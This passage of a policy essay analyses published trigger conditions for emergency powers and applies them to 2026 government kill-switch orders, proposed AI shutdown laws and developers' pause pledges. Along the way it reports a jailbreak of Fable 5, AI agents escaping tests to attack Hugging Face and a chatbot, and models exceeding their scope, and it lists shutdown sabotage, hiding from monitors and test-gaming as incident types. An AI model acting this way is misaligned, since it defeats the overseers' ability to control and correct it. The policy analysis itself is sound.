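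The threat can therefore make a chemical attack less likely but nuclear use more likely overall. Suppose that without a threat there is a 10 per cent chance of a chemical attack, and a 10 per cent chance that the president responds to one with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is 1 per cent. If the threat cuts the chance of an attack to 6 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 40 per cent, the overall chance rises to 2.4 per cent. With a 40 per cent chance of a nuclear response, the threat would have to prevent three-quarters of attacks to keep the overall chance at 1 per cent.

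The 1991 Gulf War shows that the public does not always punish a president who limits his response after an adversary violates a stated condition. That January, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. He had privately decided against a nuclear response. Iraq did not use chemical weapons in the war, but it set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. Bush did not use nuclear weapons, and Americans did not punish him for it. He had never said what the response would be, and he was winning the war.

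### The red line in Syria

President Barack Obama came closer to trapping himself with a stated condition over Syria. In August 2012 he told reporters that a "red line" for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. His words committed him only to reconsider, but much of his audience heard a promise to use force.

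The trigger was also unclear. In the spring of 2013, American intelligence agencies concluded with varying confidence that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. It was debatable whether this amounted to "a whole bunch". In June the administration responded by promising more help to Syrian rebels. On 21 August an attack on the Damascus suburbs killed more than 1,400 people, according to the American government.

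Obama decided to launch air strikes but announced on 31 August that he would first ask Congress for approval. Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, had just lost a vote on military action by 285 to 272, and the French president, François Hollande, would not act alone. Congress never held a final vote, because Russia and the United States agreed in September on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

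*Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs* points out that Obama, Cameron and Hollande did not suffer a significant domestic backlash. At the start of September, a Pew poll found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed air strikes and 29 per cent supported them. Two weeks later, 67 per cent approved of Obama's decision to delay them and try diplomacy. This fits Snyder and Borghard's argument that voters who dislike a policy will not punish a leader for abandoning it.

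The case is an imperfect test, though, because Syria handed over the weapons it had declared, which let Obama argue that the threat of force had worked. He might also have considered air strikes after an attack on that scale even if he had never mentioned a red line. Still, concern for American credibility was one of his advisers' main arguments for striking, so his statement probably brought him closer to an attack that most voters did not want. He could share the decision by going to Congress, but a holder of emergency powers who can act alone may not have that option.

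### Presidents who act alone at home

With domestic emergency powers, voters may care less about what a president said than about whether he had the authority to act. Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski's *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018) reports three national survey experiments in which Americans rated presidents and their policies less favourably when the president had acted alone than when Congress had passed a law. The penalty was largest among people who supported the policy's aims, presumably because its opponents disapproved of the president either way.

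Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner were more sceptical in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017). Across five survey experiments, they found that people judged unilateral action mainly by whether they liked the policy and the president's party. The two results are partly compatible. People may prefer a law to a presidential order when they can have either, but presidents often act alone because Congress will not pass the law, so their supporters have to choose between the order and no new policy.

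Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in February 2019. In a Marist poll that month, about six in ten Americans disapproved, but around 85 per cent of Republicans approved. Most Republicans in Congress depended on voters who supported the declaration, which helped Trump's veto of the resolution to end the emergency survive. Disapproval among Democrats was widespread but had little effect on him.

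Reeves and Rogowski compared presidential orders with legislation, not lawful emergencies with ones that break their published conditions. A more direct experiment would describe the same emergency measure to everyone and vary whether it met a stated trigger, whether the public knew the trigger in advance, and whether respondents supported the measure. If published limits have an effect of their own, approval should fall most when people knew the trigger and the leader ignored it.

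### When punishment is likely

Voters have to find out about a breach before they can punish it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that Fearon's theory implicitly depends on a free press for this reason. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that press freedom and the rules for removing a leader help determine the size of audience costs. Secret surveillance or a private instruction to a central bank can break a published limit without any voter noticing.

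An unambiguous trigger also makes punishment more likely, because it leaves the leader fewer excuses. Obama could argue about how many chemical weapons it took to cross his red line, but President Yoon could not dispute that 190 South Korean legislators had voted to end martial law.

For the public to punish a breach, someone also has to gain by drawing attention to it. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) examines how citizens learn about a policy from politicians and the press. Politicians have their own reasons to praise or condemn a policy, and media reports may be inaccurate or biased. Voters therefore have reason to discount criticism from an opposition party that would have objected whatever the leader did. Criticism from the leader's own side is harder to dismiss, as when Han Dong-hoon, the head of Yoon's party, called for martial law to end.

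All three conditions were present when George H. W. Bush broke his promise about taxes. He told the 1988 Republican convention, "Read my lips: no new taxes", but in 1990 he accepted a budget that raised them. The promise was clear and the breach was obvious. Pat Buchanan used it against him in the 1992 Republican primaries, as did Bill Clinton, who beat him in the general election. The recession of 1990–91 probably cost Bush more votes, but his rivals at least thought the broken promise was worth campaigning on.

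Even then, people who express disapproval in a survey may not act on it because, as in Weingast's coordination game, each may doubt that enough others will join them. An election partly solves this problem by giving them a date on which to act together, but a leader who uses an emergency power early in a term may not face one for years.

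## Government power to shut down AI models

Lawmakers in several places have proposed a declared power to shut down AI models, but a government may act without one. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force a company to switch off two models, although Congress had never passed a law about shutting models down.

### The June 2026 order

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and its toned-down consumer version, Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

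Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them without a jailbreak.

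*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's more alarming account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If he is right, Anthropic had a private warning before it received the letter, which took effect immediately.

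Outsiders had little basis for choosing between these accounts. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, but the letter did not explain what dangerous use the models had made possible. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists other suspected causes, including Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and a report that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecom company.

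The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that none had been as broad as this one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

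Using a model online may not count as exporting it. The user receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers. Rozenshtein thought that some answers might be controlled information, which made the legal theory at least plausible. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the theory, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on it.

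Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and according to R Street the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street regards the Commerce letter as the same kind of licensing that the president had ruled out. That may be too strong, since an order can decline to create a licensing scheme without preventing officials from using another law. But a company that had relied on the disclaimer would have been badly misled.

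The Commerce Department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 in late June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, and the second condition is so broad that it hardly limits him.

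That same month OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, restricted its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly said the process was not optimal. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but it had just seen a rival lose its newest products overnight, so officials probably would not have needed to mention export controls to put pressure on it.

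### What published conditions would have changed

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived. Froman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise argues that without a statute the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions".

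Bernie Fraser, a former Australian central banker, predicted that governments without a formal override would find another way, and the order resembles what he described. Export law was badly suited to the job because it sorts people by nationality. On paper, any American could still have used the jailbreak, while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have used the model to help fix it. A law written for dangerous models might have let officials disable one risky capability and leave the rest running.

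With a published standard for shutting down a model, both sides would have known what they had to prove, even if they still disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious. For example, if the law had required an imminent catastrophe, Lutnick would have had to argue that the jailbreak threatened one, and Anthropic could have answered that claim instead of guessing at his reasons.

Just Security suggests that, even without a new law, Commerce could have published the nature of the threat, the steps that would end the restrictions, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Other developers could then have checked their own products. A secret order can stop one company's model but gives the rest of the industry little idea of what to avoid.

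### The designs on offer

The main proposals differ in how soon officials may act and what they must do afterwards. The European Union can already restrict models, but more slowly than the emergency orders proposed elsewhere would allow.

| | Who acts | Trigger | Main checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | Proportionate response, report to Congress, reconsideration, appeal court | House bill introduced 23 July 2026 |
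| Amendment NC12, United Kingdom | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a breach or failure posing a catastrophic risk | Report to Parliament within seven days | Debated in the Commons on 16 June 2026; similar amendment proposed in the Lords |
| California recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Least restrictive measure, court review, inquiry afterwards | Published November 2026; needs legislation |
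| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | Fines only after a formal procedure, with review by the EU's Court of Justice | Law; Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |

U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. The company must also sell access to the technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down, and to report a "covered incident" to the government within 15 days. There are four kinds of incident:

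- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

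Under the bill, when there is a credible risk of an incident, officials are to consider graduated responses, starting with slowing the system down or disabling one capability. But the Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The order has no expiry date, unlike a direction to the Bank of England under section 19.

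Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran present their bill as a response to the June order. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" and that the bill addresses the problem. On the public facts, the bill probably would not have authorised the June order. A partner had shown that Fable could be misused, but nobody had reported deaths or damage, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where people probe a model for weaknesses. Fable had also earned nothing in 2025, so it would not have met the revenue test if "technology" means a particular model. The Secretary could correct that by rule, since the bill requires officials to update its main definitions.

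The exclusion for testing is useful because developers would have a reason to test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. But it is unclear where testing ends. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A developer could argue that the attack was part of a structured test, while the government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers.

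UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow earlier action, because a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe would be enough once a breach has happened. It covers data centres as well as the AI systems they run. Their operators would have to install secure lines for receiving orders, hold regular exercises, and complete a review before restarting. The amendment would let ministers create the power by regulation, rather than creating it directly. Companies could go to the High Court, and possibly receive compensation, when officials act against a suspected breach of those regulations. The amendment does not expressly give the same right to a company that only receives a shutdown direction.

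Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who proposed the AI kill switch amendment, told the Commons that Britain was "not truly sovereign" while it was helpless in an AI emergency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with him on the text, stresses in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it would put a definition of superintelligence into law. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the amendment among the new clauses before the Commons on 16 June. In the Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

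California's recommendations would give developers the first responsibility for containing a dangerous system, and state officials would step in if a developer refused, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that an emergency order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

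These are recommendations to legislators, who can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom justifies them by citing the lack of federal oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He will not be in office to carry them out, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature to make them law, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *California moves to take the AI off switch from companies*.

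The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. If the provider ignores a formal request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission strong leverage in a long dispute about a model's risks, but they are less useful in an emergency, such as when a model is attacking a hospital.

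The Kill Switch Act, like any other bill, will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. In August, Congressman Ted Lieu urged his colleagues to pass it by the end of the year (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September. Eight days later, the Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name, saying that humans must remain in control of complex AI systems (ITPro, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). Semafor has since reported a growing consensus around a different Senate bill, drafted by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Cruz says it will address biological and nuclear risks.

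### Safer systems or hidden incidents

The first term in the identity for P(use) is the probability that the trigger occurs. Developers have considerable influence over it because they decide how carefully to train, test and monitor their models. A company that could lose its main product after a serious incident has an extra reason to prevent one.

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also expect the duty to build a switch to be useful even if no official ever orders its use. A developer with a working switch could stop an incident before it met the legal trigger. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Many businesses that use AI have no tested switch of their own. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an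 active AI agent in real time.

The trigger could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. A report gives officials the evidence they need to order a shutdown, so a company may prefer to fix the problem and say nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full shutdown costs a company 100 and half of reported incidents lead to one. If officials discover a hidden incident, they always order a full shutdown and add a penalty of 40. On these figures alone, reporting costs the company 50 on average, and hiding the incident costs less than that if the chance of discovery is below about 36%.

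| Chance that officials discover a hidden incident | What a report may lead to | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full shutdown, costing 100 | 50 | 42 |
| 40% | Full shutdown, costing 100 | 50 | 56 |
| 30% | Partial restriction, costing 30 | 15 | 42 |

In the first row, the company does better by hiding the incident. Better detection changes that, and so does a milder response to companies that come forward. The graduated measures in the Kill Switch Act and California's least-restrictive rule therefore protect companies from overreaction and also reduce what they lose by reporting an incident.

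The Kill Switch Act also encourages reporting by requiring officials to take voluntary disclosure into account when setting a penalty, and freedom-of-information laws would not apply to what companies submit in confidence. But the maximum penalty for late reporting is $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, and a very large developer might rather pay that than lose its best model. Companies also have to consider that an incident report could become evidence in a lawsuit like the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The attorney general sued in the same week that the state published its recommendations.

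Some incidents already go unreported under existing laws, though not always because a company has decided that silence is in its interest. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason. A clearer trigger for reporting would help, because a company can't easily claim to be confused about a rule that plainly covers what happened.

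California's current law, SB 53, is narrower. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), it requires reports of incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, and advocates of regulation want it to cover more incidents like this year's hackings. The November recommendations would expand the list and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan. Officials would learn of problems sooner, but would often have to judge them before the company had worked out what went wrong.

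Developers can also stay just below a published threshold, as some French employers do. This would be easiest where the threshold depends on something they control. A company could spend slightly under $100 million on computing for a model and use a larger model's answers to improve it. It could also keep its most capable system for internal use, because the Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer their technology to others. The law would then not cover systems used only inside the company, even though they might cause damage there.

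The threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage is harder to exploit because nobody can plan an accident to fall just below it. Companies would more likely dispute the total afterwards. Three firms might blame each other for the same outage. Before issuing the order, the Secretary would then have to decide how much of the loss one model had caused.

### Whether officials would act in time

The next term, P(use|T), is the chance that officials use the power once the trigger has occurred. All four designs allow officials to use the power but do not require them to, so a minister who did nothing while a model caused a disaster would not have violated any of them.

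Officials could face strong pressure not to shut down a model. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the models it had to withdraw. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses' workflows, and smaller firms are more likely to depend on a single model. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick end to the Fable dispute partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. Officials would have even more reason to wait for better evidence if hospitals and banks used the model.

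Concern for public standing could lead a minister to delay a shutdown order. Suppose a shutdown would do the country 20 units of harm but prevent 200 if the danger is real. Officials should act once the chance that it is real exceeds 10 per cent. But if the minister would lose 5 points of public standing after a needless shutdown and 10 after failing to prevent a disaster, acting is better for the minister only when that chance exceeds about 33 per cent. Between 10 and 33 per cent, the minister would be better off withholding an order that would benefit the country.

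Reporting rules could make officials even more reluctant to issue shutdown orders. The Kill Switch Act and the UK amendment require officials to explain an order to legislators, but neither requires them to explain a decision not to issue one. An official who sets aside an incident report may never have to defend that choice. Requiring officials to give a written reason each time they decide against an order, perhaps privately to a committee, would make them less comfortable with inaction.

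Companies have influenced whether governments get these powers. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. Several of those developers had fought it fiercely. He changed his position after this year's incidents, when public alarm was much greater. AI laboratories and advocacy groups are now giving Senate staff feedback on the unpublished Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft. Legislators need technical advice that the companies can provide, but the companies can also use that access to ask for a higher trigger threshold or a slower procedure.

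Voters may push the other way. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring developers to keep a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite another in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Still, voters who support a shutdown requirement may object to its use on a product they need for work.

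The June order shows that officials will sometimes act quickly, on disputed evidence and at considerable cost. But the order targeted a company the administration was already fighting in court. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply them to other models with similar abilities. The episode therefore gives little reason to expect equally quick action against a company the administration likes. If political favour decides which company gets an order, P(use|T) may be close to 1 for one developer and close to 0 for another after the same kind of incident.

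Officials must also find out that something is wrong. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin of the security company Guardrail Technologies calls detection "the real bottleneck". Independent auditors could help, but a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they inspect. California's advisers have suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them.

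An order may also solve only part of the problem. Marlin points out that criminals can run open models, whose weights anyone can download, or foreign ones that no American official controls. Switching off a model also would not undo the break-ins it had already carried out. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable. It calls for developers to plan shutdowns with cloud providers and have outsiders check that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere.

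This limits government shutdown orders mainly to large commercial services, which are also the systems most likely to have a developer that can switch them off voluntarily. Under California's plan, the state would act only if that developer refused. If the state's power is credible, it might therefore issue few orders, as in the central-bank example, where the bank gives way just before an override.

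### Orders outside the trigger

The last term, P(use|not T), covers orders issued when no qualifying emergency exists. R Street fears that the June letter has made such orders easier to issue, because any later administration can now use export controls in the same way against a company it finds inconvenient. Jackson's "loaded weapon" warning raised a similar concern about court judgments, but the precedent here is weaker because Commerce withdrew the order before any court had approved it. R Street also warns that arbitrary rules encourage companies to game them or comply selectively.

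Supporters of a statute hope that clear conditions would prevent such orders, but the wording of the Kill Switch Act only partly achieves that. It defines a loss-of-control scenario to include a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, that could cover a programming assistant that deletes a file to make a test pass. If such incidents happen every week, the condition for an order is nearly always met and no longer limits the use of the power. An official who wanted to punish a company could search its incident reports for a pretext.

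The duty to act proportionately would then be the main protection. A court would probably reject a total shutdown over a deleted file, but perhaps only after the shutdown had done damage. Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request is treated as refused if the Secretary doesn't reply within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The Fable controls lasted only 18 days, so an ordinary appeal might not have finished before they ended.

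A false alarm or a forged instruction could have the same effect as an abusive order. Marlin warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. The UK amendment's secure lines and regular exercises would reduce this risk. A government can make the power public without publishing the passwords, telephone numbers or technical steps an attacker would want.

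The larger gap in the American bill is that it leaves other powers in place. Nothing in its text stops Commerce from sending another export-control letter when the conditions for a shutdown order have not been met. The Bank of England Act avoided this problem by narrowing the Treasury's older power. Without a similar clause, the Kill Switch Act would give the government a second way to shut down a model without limiting the first.

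Foreign governments have reason to care about that omission. After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's control over access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. Froman expects some foreign customers to choose open models, mostly Chinese, over American ones that they could lose without warning. A government that uses its power carelessly may therefore weaken it, because users who fear losing access will move to models it cannot shut down.

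## AI developers' public promises to stop

AI developers can also stop work on a model without a government order, and several have published the conditions under which they would. Each company would be using this power on itself. It would bear the loss from stopping, it decides whether the conditions have been met, and it can change them, so outsiders have more reason than usual to doubt that it will keep its promise.

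### If-then policies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy relied on what Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a stated capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not put the safeguards in place fast enough.

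OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model at the High level makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

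A company can already stop its own work without anyone's permission, so declaring that it may stop if a given condition is met adds very little. Outsiders gain a new reason to expect a stop only if the company promises that it will.

| Clause | What the company declared | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It will pause training if safeguards fall behind | Promise |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies will not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds | Promise |
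| OpenAI, High level | It will not release a model until safeguards are sufficient | Promise |
| OpenAI, Critical level | It will halt development until it has specified adequate standards | Promise, which OpenAI can discharge by writing the standards |
| OpenAI, careless rivals | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only on stated conditions | Permission with a limit |
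| Anthropic, 2026 | It will publish safety goals and grade its own progress | No promise to stop |

OpenAI also judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes the standard for the High level as too vague for readers to tell how much assurance would be enough.

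### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it releases a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

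One of Anthropic's reasons was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act too.

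Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and doubted that it could meet the requirements for future models on its own. It cited a report in which RAND called the security needed to protect models from theft by the most capable states "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as its reasons.

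According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

In Anthropic's defence, its earlier policy had always allowed for revision and included a warning that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it did not ignore a pause that was already due. But a promise that the speaker may withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives outsiders very little protection, and the policy had that weakness from the start.

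### OpenAI reaches a threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that point until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

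On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI tightened security and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls, while other work on the model continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, initially limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

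On a generous reading, OpenAI kept its promise. Until 1 September it had neither ruled out nor confirmed the Critical level, and by then it had set out the required controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

A stricter reader would object that OpenAI kept developing parts of Astra while it was still deciding what the Critical standard should be. The company had also expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way, and two weeks later OpenAI approved Astra for release under the existing version. This was not a clear breach, because OpenAI had only said it expected to update the framework and had not promised to. Still, OpenAI stopped only part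 of the development, although the framework had led readers to expect a complete stop.

The release decision shows that the word "sufficient" leaves a lot of discretion. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get around its limits on hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework sets no minimum score for this test, so outsiders cannot tell what score would have delayed the release.

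The framework probably affected what OpenAI told the public. It already defined a Critical model, and OpenAI disclosed its concern within a day of forming it, long before the company had to explain a finished product.

### The stops of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, but seldom because a published threshold clearly required it.

| When | What stopped | What led to it | Did a published promise require it? |
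|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI's riskier research runs, including two weeks of training on its latest models | Attack on Hugging Face, then concern about Astra | Partly, once Astra might be Critical |
| August | Anthropic's external cyber tests and some higher-risk training | Discovery that its models had breached real systems during tests | No clear requirement |
| September | Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | Arguably, for Critical models |
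| October | Planned release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Probably |
| November | Start of training for Anthropic's next model | No specific incident | No |

The framework's main triggers concern what a model can do, but the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI could not contain its agents. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, the framework commits OpenAI only to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company went further and immediately suspended model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

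Sam Altman presented OpenAI's slowdown as keeping an old promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, a condition nobody outside the company can check. The same month, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

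The September stop was more plausibly based on a published rule. OpenAI had already designated Astra as Critical, so the framework required adequate safeguards during its development. An agent's escape from its restrictions was evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI nevertheless described the pause as a choice. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it cited the pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

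OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest match between a developer's promise to stop and an actual stop. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a highly capable model without adequate safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but does not tie the decision to a particular clause.

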